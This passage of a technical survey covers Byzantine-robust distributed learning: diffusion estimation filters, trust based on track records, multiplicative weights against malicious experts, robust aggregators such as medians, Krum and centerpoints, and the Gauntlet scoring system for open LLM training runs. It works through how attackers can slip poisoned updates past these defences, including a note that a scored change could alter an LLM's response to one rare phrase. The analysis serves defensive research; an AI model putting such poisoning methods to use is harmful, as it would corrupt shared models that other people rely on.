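An attacker has more such directions to look for when the model has many parameters. In *FedSharp*, Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues (2026) study 100 nodes, 33 of them Byzantine, that train neural networks around a ring over noisy links. In their "hidden attack", a Byzantine node sends the average of the honest models with a large shift in a single parameter, which hardly changes the loss. Averaging also reduces the link noise that honest models pick up as they pass from node to node, so the attacker's model tends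 to score better than an honest one under a rule based on loss.

Their remedy is to screen the models before comparing their losses. A node takes the median of the received models, parameter by parameter, and rejects any model whose deviation from that median is concentrated in one parameter. It then averages the 33 remaining models with the lowest loss. On handwritten digits this gave an accuracy of 93.5–94.9% across attacks and data splits, against 29.4–38.1% for *Basil*, which picks the single model with the lowest loss. Much of that gap arose without deception. When the attackers sent random models, *Basil* rejected all of them, and Sinha and colleagues attribute its decline mainly to link noise. The screen also looks only for deviation concentrated in one parameter, so an attacker could try spreading its shift over many parameters that barely affect the loss.

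A node that can't rely on its own readings might instead compare new messages with old ones. In *Low-Communication Resilient Distributed Estimation Algorithm Based on Memory Mechanism* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025), each node stores the estimates it recently accepted. An anomaly detector fits a tight boundary around the stored estimates and the new messages, giving more weight to the stored ones. The node rejects whatever falls outside the boundary and averages the rest equally. To save computation, it retrains the detector only when it flags at least half of the neighbours that share its target, since the method assumes that fewer than half are under attack.

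In simulations with 15 nodes, three under attack at a time, this method beat several earlier algorithms when they exchanged the same number of messages. But the attacks added random Gaussian values to readings or messages, and the convergence analysis covers the case in which the node detects every attack. The memory also covered only two rounds. An attacker that shifted its messages in steps smaller than the spread of honest messages would stay inside the boundary, and each accepted message would help set the next boundary. Because the node no longer uses its own data as the reference, its neighbours can again influence the reference it measures error against.

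## Trust earned by a track record

The guarantee for the loss-based rule concerns the true loss of a neighbour's newest message, but in practice the node judges each neighbour by a moving average of losses:

$$\varphi_{\ell k}(i) = (1-\nu)\,\varphi_{\ell k}(i-1) + \nu\,\big(d_k(i)-u_{k,i}\,\psi_{\ell,i}\big)^2 .$$

Li and colleagues justify this by showing that the average converges, in expectation, to the loss of the neighbour's estimates. This result holds if the loss settles, but a Byzantine neighbour can prevent that. Their simulated attackers sent only random values, so they never had a good record to exploit.

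### What a good record can hide

Suppose that $u = 1$ and that a neighbour has sent the true value for a long time. Its recorded loss is then the noise variance $\sigma^2$. The node's own estimates are slightly worse, so its own recorded loss is $\sigma^2 + m$, where $m$ is the neighbour's margin. Now the neighbour sends $w + \delta$. On average, its recorded loss becomes

$$(1-\nu)\,\sigma^2 + \nu\,(\sigma^2+\delta^2) = \sigma^2 + \nu\,\delta^2 .$$

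The filter accepts the message if this is at most $\sigma^2 + m$, which means

$$|\delta| \le \sqrt{m/\nu} .$$

In the running example, with a step size of 0.1 and a noise variance of 0.04, each correction adds noise with a variance of $0.1^2 \times 0.04 = 0.0004$ to the node's own estimate. If this is the margin and the forgetting factor is 0.01, the neighbour can hide a displacement of 0.2, ten times the typical error of the node's own estimate. The neighbour's recorded loss rises from 0.0400 to 0.0404, so its weight hardly changes. If all five sources pass the filter, the message gets about a fifth of the weight and moves the node's estimate by 0.04.

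The margin also fluctuates by chance, typically by about 0.0006. An attacker that knows the node's records could wait until the margin reaches 0.001 and then hide a displacement of 0.32.

A shorter memory gives less weight to past behaviour, but it makes a steady displacement harder to detect. The last column below applies the earlier detection limit to a moving average, which is equivalent to averaging about $2/\nu - 1$ independent readings.

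| Forgetting factor | Largest one-off displacement a good record hides | Smallest steady displacement the node can detect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.63 | 0.009 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

The two limits are equal at a forgetting factor of about 0.07, where both are roughly 0.075. The middle column is an average, though, and the node tests each new message on a single reading, so whether a message passes depends partly on chance. A displacement of 0.2 passes about half the time with a forgetting factor of 0.01 and about a third of the time with 0.1, so shortening the memory helps less than you would expect from the table.

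A node can avoid much of this trade-off by storing old readings instead of old losses and testing only the newest message on all of them. R-DLMSAW computes its losses this way. With 100 stored readings and the same noise, the detection limit is 0.04 whether the displacement is one-off or steady, and past good behaviour does not lower the loss. This method needs more storage and computation, and the old readings make the losses misleading if the target moves.

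An attacker that wants to bias the node's long-run estimate does better with small, steady lies than by saving up its credit for one large lie. The filter roughly limits the running average of $\delta^2$ to $m$, so one displacement of 0.2 uses as much of the allowance as a hundred displacements of 0.02, which add up to ten times as much total push. Saving up credit suits an attacker that cares about the estimate at one moment, such as when a robot acts on it.

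### Prediction with expert advice

Learning theorists have studied trust based on past performance in a simpler setting. A forecaster hears predictions from $N$ experts in each of $T$ rounds, combines them into its own prediction, and then learns the true outcome. Each prediction has a loss between 0 and 1. The standard method is multiplicative weights, which Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, trace through many fields that use variants of it. A common version gives expert $i$ the weight

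$$p_i(t) = \frac{e^{-\eta L_i(t-1)}}{\sum_j e^{-\eta L_j(t-1)}} ,$$

where $L_i(t-1)$ is the expert's total loss so far and $\eta$ is a learning rate. After each round, the forecaster in effect multiplies every expert's weight by $e^{-\eta \times \text{loss}}$ and rescales.

This rule never discounts old losses, and it separates good experts from bad ones far more sharply than inverse-loss weights do. If two experts have average losses of 0.1 and 0.2, inverse-loss weights always give the worse one a third of the total weight. Multiplicative weights with $\eta = 0.0745$ reduce its share to about 0.06% after 1,000 rounds.

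The usual measure of success is regret, the forecaster's total loss $\hat L$ minus that of the best single expert. If the loss is convex, then

$$\hat L - \min_i L_i \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8} .$$

The best choice of $\eta$ makes the right side $\sqrt{(T \ln N)/2}$. With five experts, this is about 28 over 1,000 rounds, or 0.028 per round, and it falls to 0.0028 per round over 100,000 rounds. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) notes that no method can improve on growth of order $\sqrt{T \log N}$ in general.

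The proof tracks the sum $W = \sum_i e^{-\eta L_i}$. It starts at $N$ and ends no lower than $e^{-\eta \min_i L_i}$, the best expert's own term. In each round, $W$ shrinks by a factor of at most $e^{-\eta \ell + \eta^2/8}$, where $\ell$ is the weighted average of the experts' losses, and convexity makes the forecaster's loss no larger than $\ell$. Multiplying over all rounds gives

$$e^{-\eta \min_i L_i} \le N\, e^{-\eta \hat L + \eta^2 T/8} ,$$

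and taking logarithms gives the bound.

This argument doesn't depend on where the losses come from, so the bound holds even if the experts lie, collude or adapt their predictions to the current weights. A malicious expert can gain weight by being right, but each lie adds to its total loss, which the forecaster never discards.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks for a diffusion network, because it compares the forecaster only with the best single expert. With ten equally noisy nodes, a forecaster that only matched the best node would miss the entire tenfold gain from cooperation.

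The bound also covers only the total loss, so it allows large losses in a few rounds if the others go well. A node that earns trust and later sends bad data could still cause such losses. The bound also requires that the forecaster learn the truth after each round and that losses lie between 0 and 1. A node gets only a noisy reading, and its squared prediction error has no upper limit. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* treats one form of unreliable feedback, in which losses are random but an adversary tampers moderately with what the forecaster observes. In that setting, a version of multiplicative weights with a decreasing learning rate keeps the regret constant as the number of rounds grows.

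### An expert that lies selectively

*Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) examines how much harm a malicious expert can do within the regret bound. A forecaster uses yes-or-no predictions from two experts. The honest expert is right with probability $q$. The malicious one knows the true outcome and can choose to lie. Whenever an expert is wrong, the forecaster multiplies its weight by a fixed factor $\varepsilon$ below 1.

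If the malicious expert must fix its whole plan in advance, always lying is close to optimal over a long period. Etesami and colleagues conclude that multiplicative weights are not robust, since a naive liar does almost as much harm as a clever one. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same result, because the forecaster's average loss tends to $1-q$, which is what it would lose by following the honest expert alone. The liar therefore achieves nothing in the long run. This second interpretation is more useful to a node deciding whether to cooperate.

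The result changes if the malicious expert can adapt. Bayraktar and colleagues give it a simple strategy: lie when its weight is $\rho$, and tell the truth when its weight has dropped one step, to

$$g(\rho) = \frac{1}{1+(1/\rho-1)/\varepsilon} .$$

When both experts are right or both are wrong, their relative weights don't change. The malicious expert therefore loses weight by lying when the honest one is right, and regains it by telling the truth when the honest one is wrong. In the long run, it spends a share $1-q$ of the rounds at the higher weight and a share $q$ at the lower one. The forecaster's average loss is

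$$1-q + q\,(1-q)\,\big(\rho-g(\rho)\big) ,$$

which is always more than $1-q$.

Suppose the honest expert is right 80% of the time and both experts start with equal weights. Following the honest expert alone would give an average loss of 0.20 per round. If the forecaster halves an expert's weight after each mistake, this strategy raises the loss to 0.227. Larger cuts increase the loss because they apply equally to the honest expert's mistakes. Cutting the weight by 90% gives a loss of 0.265, while cutting it by 10% gives 0.204. Bayraktar and colleagues also prove that no strategy can push the long-run average loss above $1-q^2$, which is 0.36 here. Etesami and colleagues show how to compute the best adaptive strategy for any given number of rounds.

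This is consistent with the regret bound, which allows an excess of up to $\eta/8$ per round indefinitely when the learning rate is fixed. That is about 0.087 when the forecaster halves the weights. Bayraktar and colleagues remove the excess by decreasing the rate as $\eta_t = \sqrt{8 \ln 2 / t}$, so the average loss tends to $1-q$ whatever the malicious expert does.

A diffusion network can't easily use this remedy because it has to keep adapting, which is also why it keeps a constant step size. If the rate fell towards zero, the weights would respond more and more slowly to changes in a neighbour's quality.

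In *Prediction against a limited adversary*, Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhang (2020) study an adversary that can corrupt at most one expert, and find that the game's long-run behaviour can differ significantly with the definition of regret. In *Beating the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, Aggarwal, Castellanos Joo and Gupta (2017) run a small simulation in which an adversary controls 100 of 1,000 experts and maximises the combined weight of those 100. That weight rose for about 11 rounds before it began to fall, even though the honest experts were guessing at random.

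### Training a language model with strangers

Companies usually train large language models in data centres under a single operator. Some projects instead let anyone with suitable hardware join over the internet, so they have to combine work from unvetted participants. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, a scoring system they used to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Gauntlet runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in tokens.

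In each round, the participants start from the same shared model $\theta$, train it on some text, and upload a proposed change $\Delta$. A computer called a validator then scores a sample of the proposals:

$$\text{LossScore} = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta-\beta\Delta,\, D) .$$

Here $L$ is the prediction loss on a random batch of text $D$, and $\beta$ scales the change down to less than a normal training step, which makes the scores less noisy. A positive score means the change improves the model's predictions.

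The scores still vary greatly from round to round, but the participants' ranking within a round is more informative. The validator therefore keeps a long-run rating for each participant using OpenSkill, a system designed for ranking players in multiplayer games. It needs this record of past results because testing takes a lot of computation. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, validators could compare five participants per round, while the model took in changes from the fifteen with the highest overall scores. At least ten of those fifteen changes entered the model without a loss test in that round, after only quick checks, such as whether they arrived on time and in the right format.

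Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a participant with a good rating could still send one enormous change and disrupt the model before its rating fell. To defend against this, they limit the size of each message by scaling all changes to the same length before averaging, and then use only the sign of each entry in the result. This works like a cap on $\delta$ in the earlier calculation, since it applies however good the sender's record is. They report that the scaling greatly reduced the impact of Byzantine participants and did not slow training in simulations where everyone cooperated.

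### Copying, hoarding and other ways to get paid

Payment gives participants a motive to game the score in ways that don't harm the model. They can all see the uploads, so one could copy another's change and post it before the deadline. A participant could also register several times and submit the same change under each name. A loss test can't detect either tactic, because a copy lowers the loss as much as the original.

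Gauntlet therefore assigns each participant its own text to train on. The validator checks whether the change helps more on that text than on random text, records the result as $+1$ or $-1$, and keeps a moving average. The average should be positive for a participant that did the work and close to zero for one that copied. The validator multiplies it by the loss rating, so a copier earns little even with a high rating. Each failed basic check also cuts the average by a quarter, and five failures in a row leave 24% of it. To discourage multiple registrations, Gauntlet makes payments rise with the square of the score, so one strong entry earns more than several weak ones.

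Bittensor's guide to the project describes copying by "lazy miners" and warns of heavy penalties. According to Bittensor's documentation, some validators may also copy the scores that other validators publish and collect rewards without testing anything.

Changing the payments can create new problems. An earlier Bittensor contest, in which participants trained separate models, paid only the winner. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) reports that this encouraged participants to hoard their models. According to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*, the project behind Gauntlet later adopted winner-takes-all payments for contests between training runs. The project withholds all rewards if it detects gaming.

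### How well the scored runs worked

The 1.2-billion-parameter model trained for 20,000 rounds and scored about as well as a conventionally trained model of similar size on three benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, both scored 51.0%. The comparison is loose because participants in the open run could process as much text as they liked. That run used an estimated 100 to 200 billion tokens (word fragments), and the conventional one used 120 billion.

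Its much larger successor, described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), used Gauntlet to train a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, and each needed at least eight high-end graphics processors. On average, 24.4 participants submitted changes in a round and 16.9 had theirs included, with a limit of 20. The rejected changes included low-quality work and suspected copies. The validator also gave a negative score to any participant whose change helped more on random text than on its assigned text. It scaled changes relative to their median length.

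| Benchmark | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

The two comparison models were trained in data centres on more text, but they are old by 2026 standards. The results show that loss scoring can keep enough useful work in an open run to produce a competent model. They are much weaker evidence about sabotage, because participants earned money by lowering the loss, which gave most of them a strong incentive to help, and neither run included a planned attack. Ordinary benchmarks could also miss a change that earns a good LossScore by improving predictions on common text but alters the model's response to one rare phrase.

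Gauntlet also relies on some central control, which a diffusion network lacks. In an early version, Lidin and colleagues let the participants' models drift apart, and could no longer tell whether a score reflected the quality of a change or the difference between two models. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, a single validator, the one with the most tokens at stake, supplied the list of the top fifteen.

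Control of Bittensor came into dispute in April 2026, when Covenant AI, the developer of Gauntlet, left the network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports Covenant AI's allegation that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves held authority over a supposedly decentralised system. The Block reported the next day that Steeves denied having the power to suspend the project's rewards.

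*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes another open run, which trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, each holding only one section of the model. A central gatekeeper verified each machine's software package before letting it join, rather than scoring its effect on the loss. The training loss stayed close to that of a conventional run, despite 669 arrivals and 607 departures. Because this check doesn't rely on track records, a participant can't use a good record to hide a bad message. However, it protects the model only if a participant can't pass the check and then send something the verified software didn't produce.

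## Medians, trimmed means and how many bad nodes they tolerate

A node can also compare its neighbours' messages with one another, without using its last estimate, its readings or their track records. If most of the messages are honest, the honest ones lie close together, and the node can ignore the rest by using a rule that follows the majority. Statisticians call such a rule a robust aggregator, meaning that a minority of arbitrary inputs can shift its result only by a limited amount.

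The simplest example is the median. In the running example, the four honest values are 0.97, 0.98, 1.02 and 1.05, and their median is 1.00, halfway between the middle two. If the fourth neighbour sends 11, the median of the five values is 1.02. It is still 1.02 if the neighbour sends 1,000, because the median doesn't depend on how far the largest value is from the rest. If the neighbour sends −1,000, the median is 0.98. Whatever the fourth neighbour sends, the median stays between 0.98 and 1.02.

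A trimmed mean discards equal numbers of the smallest and largest values and averages the rest. With one discarded at each end, the result is $(0.98+1.02+1.05)/3 = 1.017$ for a message of 11 or 1,000 and 0.99 for a message of −1,000.

### Breakdown points

The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest share of bad inputs that can push its result arbitrarily far. One bad input is enough for a plain average, however large the group, so Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir (2024) give its breakdown point as zero in *Sensitivity Curve Maximization*. The breakdown point of a trimmed mean is the share discarded at each end, and for the median it is one half.

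Suppose the third honest neighbour turns bad as well, and both bad neighbours send 11. The median of 0.97, 0.98, 1.02, 11 and 11 is still 1.02. The trimmed mean discards only one of the two bad values and rises to 4.33.

An estimate usually has several entries, and the table lists the main rules for that case. $M$ is the number of unknowns, $n$ is the number of inputs (including the node's own), and $F$ is the number of bad inputs. The last column is for $n = 20$ and $M = 2$.

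| Rule | What it returns | Bad inputs it tolerates | Of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average | None | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | For each entry, the average without the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest values | $k$, which must be below $n/2$ | Up to 9 |
| Coordinate-wise median | For each entry, the middle value | Fewer than $n/2$ | 9 |
| Geometric median | The point with the smallest total distance to the inputs | Fewer than $n/2$ | 9 |
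| Krum | The input closest to its nearest neighbours | $F$, if $2F+2<n$ | 8 |
| M-estimator started from a median | An average whose weights fall with distance from the result | Close to $n/2$ | Up to 9 |
| Centerpoint | A point with enough inputs on every side | $\lceil n/(M+1)\rceil-1$ | 6 |

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, designed Krum for a central server that combines workers' gradients, the slopes of their losses. They first considered picking the input with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two colluders can defeat that rule. Suppose four nodes send the honest values above and the colluders send 1,000 and 200.8. The rule picks 200.8 because it is the mean of all six values, and the mean minimises the total squared distance.

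Krum therefore scores each input by its squared distances to its $n-F-2$ nearest others. With the fourth neighbour sending 11 and $F=1$, each score counts two others, and Krum returns 0.98, the value with the lowest score. If $F$ were 2, each score would count only one other, and two colluders that both sent 11 would each score zero, the lowest possible score. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) raises the tolerance to any $F$ below $n/2$ by counting one more neighbour. Multi-Krum, a variant, averages several of the lowest-scoring inputs.

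### Weights measured from the centre of the messages

M-estimators connect these rules to the error-driven weights of the earlier sections. Vlaski, Schroth and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Efficient Aggregation for Distributed Learning*, write the mean and both medians as special cases of one problem, which is to find the $w$ that minimises a total penalty $\sum_\ell a_{\ell k}\,\rho(\psi_\ell-w)$. A squared penalty gives the mean, and an absolute one gives the median. For a single unknown, setting the derivative to zero and rearranging gives

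$$w = \frac{\sum_\ell a_{\ell k}\,b(\psi_\ell-w)\,\psi_\ell}{\sum_\ell a_{\ell k}\,b(\psi_\ell-w)}, \qquad b(y)=\frac{\rho'(y)}{y} .$$

This is a weighted average again, with each weight multiplied by a factor $b$ that depends on the message's distance from the combined result $w$. Distance-based weights instead use the distance from the node's own last estimate. Because $w$ appears on both sides of the equation, the node starts with the median as $w$, then repeatedly computes the weights and takes the average until the result settles. Tukey's version of $b$ falls smoothly to zero, so it rejects distant messages completely.

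The next table applies the rules to two cases from earlier sections. In the second case, a deceiver has already led the node to 1.50 and sends 1.501. The node's own value is 1.45, and the honest neighbours still send 0.97, 0.98 and 1.05.

| Rule | Constant message of 11 | Node already led to 1.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform average | 3.004 | 1.190 |
| Distance-based weights | 0.998 | 1.501 |
| Median | 1.020 | 1.050 |
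| Trimmed mean, one discarded at each end | 1.017 | 1.160 |
| Krum, $F=1$ | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Multi-Krum, best four | 1.005 | 1.113 |
| M-estimator, Tukey's weights | 1.005 | 1.051 |

All the robust rules bring the captured node most of the way back in one round. They use the honest majority of messages as their reference, which the deceiver can't move alone. When the attack starts with a message of 1.002, the median is also 1.002, so the deceiver chooses the result. But it can't raise the median above 1.02 until the honest neighbours move, which may happen if all of them are pushed slightly at once.

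### Distance from the honest average

A result can stay bounded and still be inaccurate. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, measure accuracy with a robustness coefficient $\kappa$, the smallest number for which

$$\lVert \text{result} - \bar\psi\rVert^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{n-F}\sum_{\text{honest } \ell}\lVert\psi_\ell-\bar\psi\rVert^2$$

holds for all possible inputs, where $\bar\psi$ is the honest average. No rule can have a coefficient below $F/(n-2F)$. To see why, take five inputs, four equal to 0 and one equal to 1, with $F=1$. The 1 may be the bad input, in which case all the honest inputs agree and the rule must return 0. But the 1 may be honest and one of the zeros bad. The honest average is then 0.25 and the honest variance 0.1875, so the squared error of 0.0625 is a third of the variance.

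This lower bound and the trimmed mean's coefficient both shrink as the share of bad inputs falls. The coefficients of Krum and both medians don't shrink, because the output of these rules can differ from the average of the honest inputs even when there is no attack. For example, the median of 0, 0 and 1 is 0, but the mean is 1/3.

Allouah and colleagues fix this by first replacing every input with the average of its $n-F$ nearest inputs, itself included. In the running example, each honest value becomes 1.005 and the 11 becomes 3.51, so the median is 1.005, which is the average of the honest values.

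Practitioners often prefer Multi-Krum to Krum, and Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, give the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. For 100 inputs with five bad ones, their bounds place the robustness coefficient between 1.07 and 6.2 for Krum, and between 0.22 and 1.9 for Multi-Krum when it averages 95 inputs. No aggregation rule can have a coefficient below 0.056.

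### Error rates for many machines

The coefficient compares the result with the honest average, which itself differs from the truth. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, studied the total error when a server combines gradients from $N$ machines. A share $\alpha$ of them is bad, and each honest machine holds $T$ readings. For one unknown, the errors are of the order

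$$\text{median: } \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt T}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{NT}}+\frac1T, \qquad \text{trimmed mean: } \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt T}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{NT}} .$$

The first term is the error caused by bad machines. An honest machine's average is off by about $1/\sqrt T$, and the bad machines can shift the median only within that spread. If the honest averages follow a normal distribution and 5% of the machines send extreme values on the same side, the median shifts by 0.07 of a standard deviation. The shift grows to 0.32 at 20% and 0.97 at 40%.

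The second term is the ordinary error of an average over all $NT$ readings. The third appears only for the median, which differs from the mean if the machines' averages have a skewed distribution. Averaging more readings reduces both the skew and the spread, so this term shrinks faster.

With 100 machines, 10,000 readings per machine and 5% of the machines bad, the three terms are 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.0001, in units of one reading's standard deviation and ignoring constants. A lone machine would have an error of 0.01. Adding machines reduces only the second term, so cooperation can reduce a lone machine's error by a factor of at most about $1/\alpha$, or 20 here.

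Yin and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error, which the trimmed mean's rate matches when there is one unknown. For $M$ unknowns the bound is of the order $\alpha/\sqrt T+\sqrt{M/(NT)}$, and the coordinate-wise rules do not achieve it. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives the error term due to bad nodes as $\alpha\sqrt M/\sqrt T$ for the median and $\alpha M/\sqrt T$ for the trimmed mean. With 100 unknowns, these are 10 and 100 times the $\alpha/\sqrt T$ term in the lower bound.

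These rates require the honest machines to draw independent readings from the same distribution. The median's rate also requires that distribution to have bounded variance and skewness, and the trimmed mean's rate requires tails that fall off at least exponentially. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows that if only the covariance is bounded, the harm to either rule grows as $\sqrt{\alpha M}$, while the best methods achieve $\sqrt\alpha$.

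### Leaving the honest region

When there are several unknowns, the coordinate-wise median can also give an answer that is not a weighted average of the honest estimates. Suppose four honest nodes estimate a position in the plane as (0, 1), (0.2, 0.8), (0.8, 0.2) and (1, 0). The coordinates of each estimate add up to 1, so the coordinates of any weighted average of them do too. If a bad neighbour sends (−1000, −1000), the coordinate-wise median is (0.2, 0.2), whose coordinates add up to only 0.4. The median is taken separately in each coordinate, so the bad message lowers both, although no honest estimate is low in both.

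The geometric median is better, at about (0.40, 0.40), but it is also off the line. Each input pulls on it with the same force whatever its distance, and only the bad input pulls it away from the line.

A centerpoint avoids this. It is a point such that every half-space containing it (in the plane, a line and everything on one side of it) also contains at least $\lceil n/(M+1)\rceil$ of the inputs. Such a point always exists. If fewer than $\lceil n/(M+1)\rceil$ inputs are bad, every centerpoint lies in the honest region, the smallest convex shape around the honest estimates. Otherwise, some half-space would contain the centerpoint but no honest estimates, and there are too few bad inputs to reach the required number. In the example, (0.5, 0.5) is a centerpoint.

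The centerpoint guarantee covers fewer bad inputs as the number of unknowns, $M$, grows. With 20 inputs, it covers nine bad ones for one unknown, where a centerpoint is just a median, but only six for two unknowns, four for three and one for ten. A node needs at least $M+2$ inputs to tolerate even one bad neighbour, which rules out models with millions of parameters. For more than three unknowns, the expected time to compute a centerpoint from $n$ inputs also grows as $n^{M-1}$, and faster approximate methods tolerate fewer bad inputs.

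Li and colleagues tested the rules on simulated robots that move towards a target while estimating where it is. Twenty robots started in a unit square, all in contact with one another, with the target at (4, 4). Six were Byzantine, the most that the centerpoint guarantee allows, and sent (0, 0) to everyone as their estimate of both the target and the group's velocity. Robots that used the uniform average or either median missed the target. Those that used centerpoints reached it, with a lower mean-square deviation (MSD) than robots working alone. Without an attack, all four rules worked.

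They repeated the test in the simulator for Robotarium, a robot testbed at Georgia Tech, and the robots using medians stopped somewhere in the middle of the arena. Li, Abbas and colleagues report the same outcome in *Resilient Multi-Robot Target Pursuit*, with 11 honest robots and five Byzantine ones.

The medians failed with 30% bad robots, well below their breakdown point of 50%. This means a breakdown point doesn't show how many bad neighbours a node can tolerate and still find its target. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to medians that fall outside the honest region. But staying inside that region guarantees only that a node's combined estimate is no further from the truth than its worst honest neighbour's. Their convergence proof uses this to show that the largest honest error never grows, but it assumes noise-free gradients, so it doesn't bound the error caused by noisy readings.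 The attackers sent a constant value, so the experiments don't show how well centerpoints handle messages that adapt to the honest ones.

### The cost when nobody attacks

In diffusion LMS, a robust aggregator changes only the combine step:

$$w_{k,i} = \mathrm{agg}\big(\{\psi_{\ell,i}\}_{\ell\in\mathcal N_k}\big) .$$

A node that uses a median or trimmed mean loses some of the noise reduction that averaging provides. If five honest estimates have independent normal errors with a variance of 1, their mean has a variance of 0.20, their trimmed mean (one discarded at each end) 0.23 and their median 0.29. In large neighbourhoods, the median's variance is 57% higher than the mean's. Medians, trimmed means and Krum in their usual form also treat all inputs alike, so a node can't benefit from giving good sensors more weight.

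Schroth and colleagues compared the mean with the coordinate-wise and geometric medians in a network of 30 nodes, where each pair had a 70% chance of being linked. The nodes learned to recognise handwritten digits from random shares of the same data. Without an attack, nodes using the mean reached an accuracy of about 98%, while nodes using either median reached about 96% and so made roughly twice as many mistakes. Nodes using the medians also learned more slowly in a linear problem with ten unknowns.

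The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum matched the mean's 98%, but this doesn't mean they protect against Byzantine nodes without drawbacks. The trimmed mean discarded only about 7% of the values at each end, so it could tolerate only that share of bad neighbours. Schroth and colleagues gave Multi-Krum the true number of Byzantine neighbours. When that number is zero, Multi-Krum averages every input and is identical to the mean. A node that doesn't know the number would have to discard some honest estimates as a precaution.

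M-estimators can recover most of the loss. Vlaski and colleagues tested one with Tukey's weights, starting from a median, on a fully connected network of 32 nodes estimating ten unknowns. Without an attack, it did about as well as averaging, and it remained accurate when Byzantine nodes added large constants to their estimates. They also prove that the long-run MSD is of the order of the step size, as in ordinary diffusion. The proof assumes that honest messages get nearly full weight and Byzantine ones nearly none. This is reasonable when a Byzantine message is far from the honest values, such as 1,000, but fails when it lies among them.

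### From a server to a neighbourhood

Most of these guarantees come from settings with a central server that sees every input. Those that hold for any list of inputs also hold for a single combine step in a network. The median of each entry stays within the honest range, the robustness coefficients still apply, and the centerpoint stays in the honest region. The limit on bad inputs becomes an F-local bound, and $n$ becomes the size of the neighbourhood.

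Rounding matters in small neighbourhoods. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) states the usual condition for a trimmed mean, that the share of values discarded must be at least the share that are bad and below one half, and rounds the number discarded down. In a neighbourhood of five, the 7% that Schroth and colleagues used is less than one value, so the trimmed mean would discard nothing and become a plain average. Krum needs at least five inputs to tolerate one bad one.

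The error rates of Yin and colleagues don't transfer as easily. They depend on having many machines that each hold many independent readings and compute gradients for the same model. A diffusion node has only a few neighbours, and each uses a single new reading to correct a different estimate. With one reading per node, the skewness term in the median's error doesn't shrink as more nodes join. Honest neighbours also share some of their errors because they have already averaged their estimates, and a rule that only compares messages can't detect an error they all share.

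Krum's original guarantee also requires the gradient to be large compared with its noise. With five inputs, one of them bad, the gradient must exceed 4.2 times the noise's standard deviation. If the nodes in the running example combined gradients using Krum, with a noise variance of 0.04, the guarantee would apply only while their estimate was more than 0.85 from the true value, so it wouldn't cover the long-run error.

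A server also gives everyone the same result. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) points out that rules such as Krum are discontinuous, so two nodes with slightly different inputs can get very different results. Spreading information through a network also takes several rounds, and each round adds some bias. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) studies nodes that only average their starting values. Even when every node is linked to every other, the limit on Byzantine nodes is one third, compared with one half for a server. Sparser networks or unequal data make matters worse. Diffusion nodes have an advantage over these because new readings keep pulling their estimates back towards the truth.

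Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) say in *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* that most robust methods for networks leave an error that never vanishes. Their alternative uses a robust aggregator only for a warm-up. Each node then tests its neighbours' gradients statistically, cuts its links to suspicious neighbours, and goes back to ordinary averaging. They prove that the honest nodes converge as fast as they would in a network without Byzantine nodes, provided the honest nodes' data come from one distribution and the Byzantine nodes' data from others. But the nodes test their neighbours only once, so a Byzantine node that behaved well until after the test would stay connected, and ordinary averaging would not limit its influence.

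## Small, consistent distortions that robust averages let through

A node that takes a median in every round limits only what a bad neighbour can do within each round. Suppose four honest nodes and one Byzantine node are all linked to one another, the true value is 1 and $u=1$. In every round, the Byzantine node sends a very high value. The median of the five messages is then the third-lowest honest value, instead of the midpoint between the second and third. With normal noise, this is on average 0.30 standard deviations above the honest average.

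All the honest nodes start each round from the same median, so their messages differ only by the noise in the latest correction, which has a standard deviation of $\mu\sigma$. The push is therefore $0.30\,\mu\sigma$ per round. With a step size of 0.1 and a noise variance of 0.04, that is only 0.006. But the honest nodes start the next round from the shifted value and get the same push again. Their readings pull them back by $\mu$ times the displacement, so on average the drift stops when

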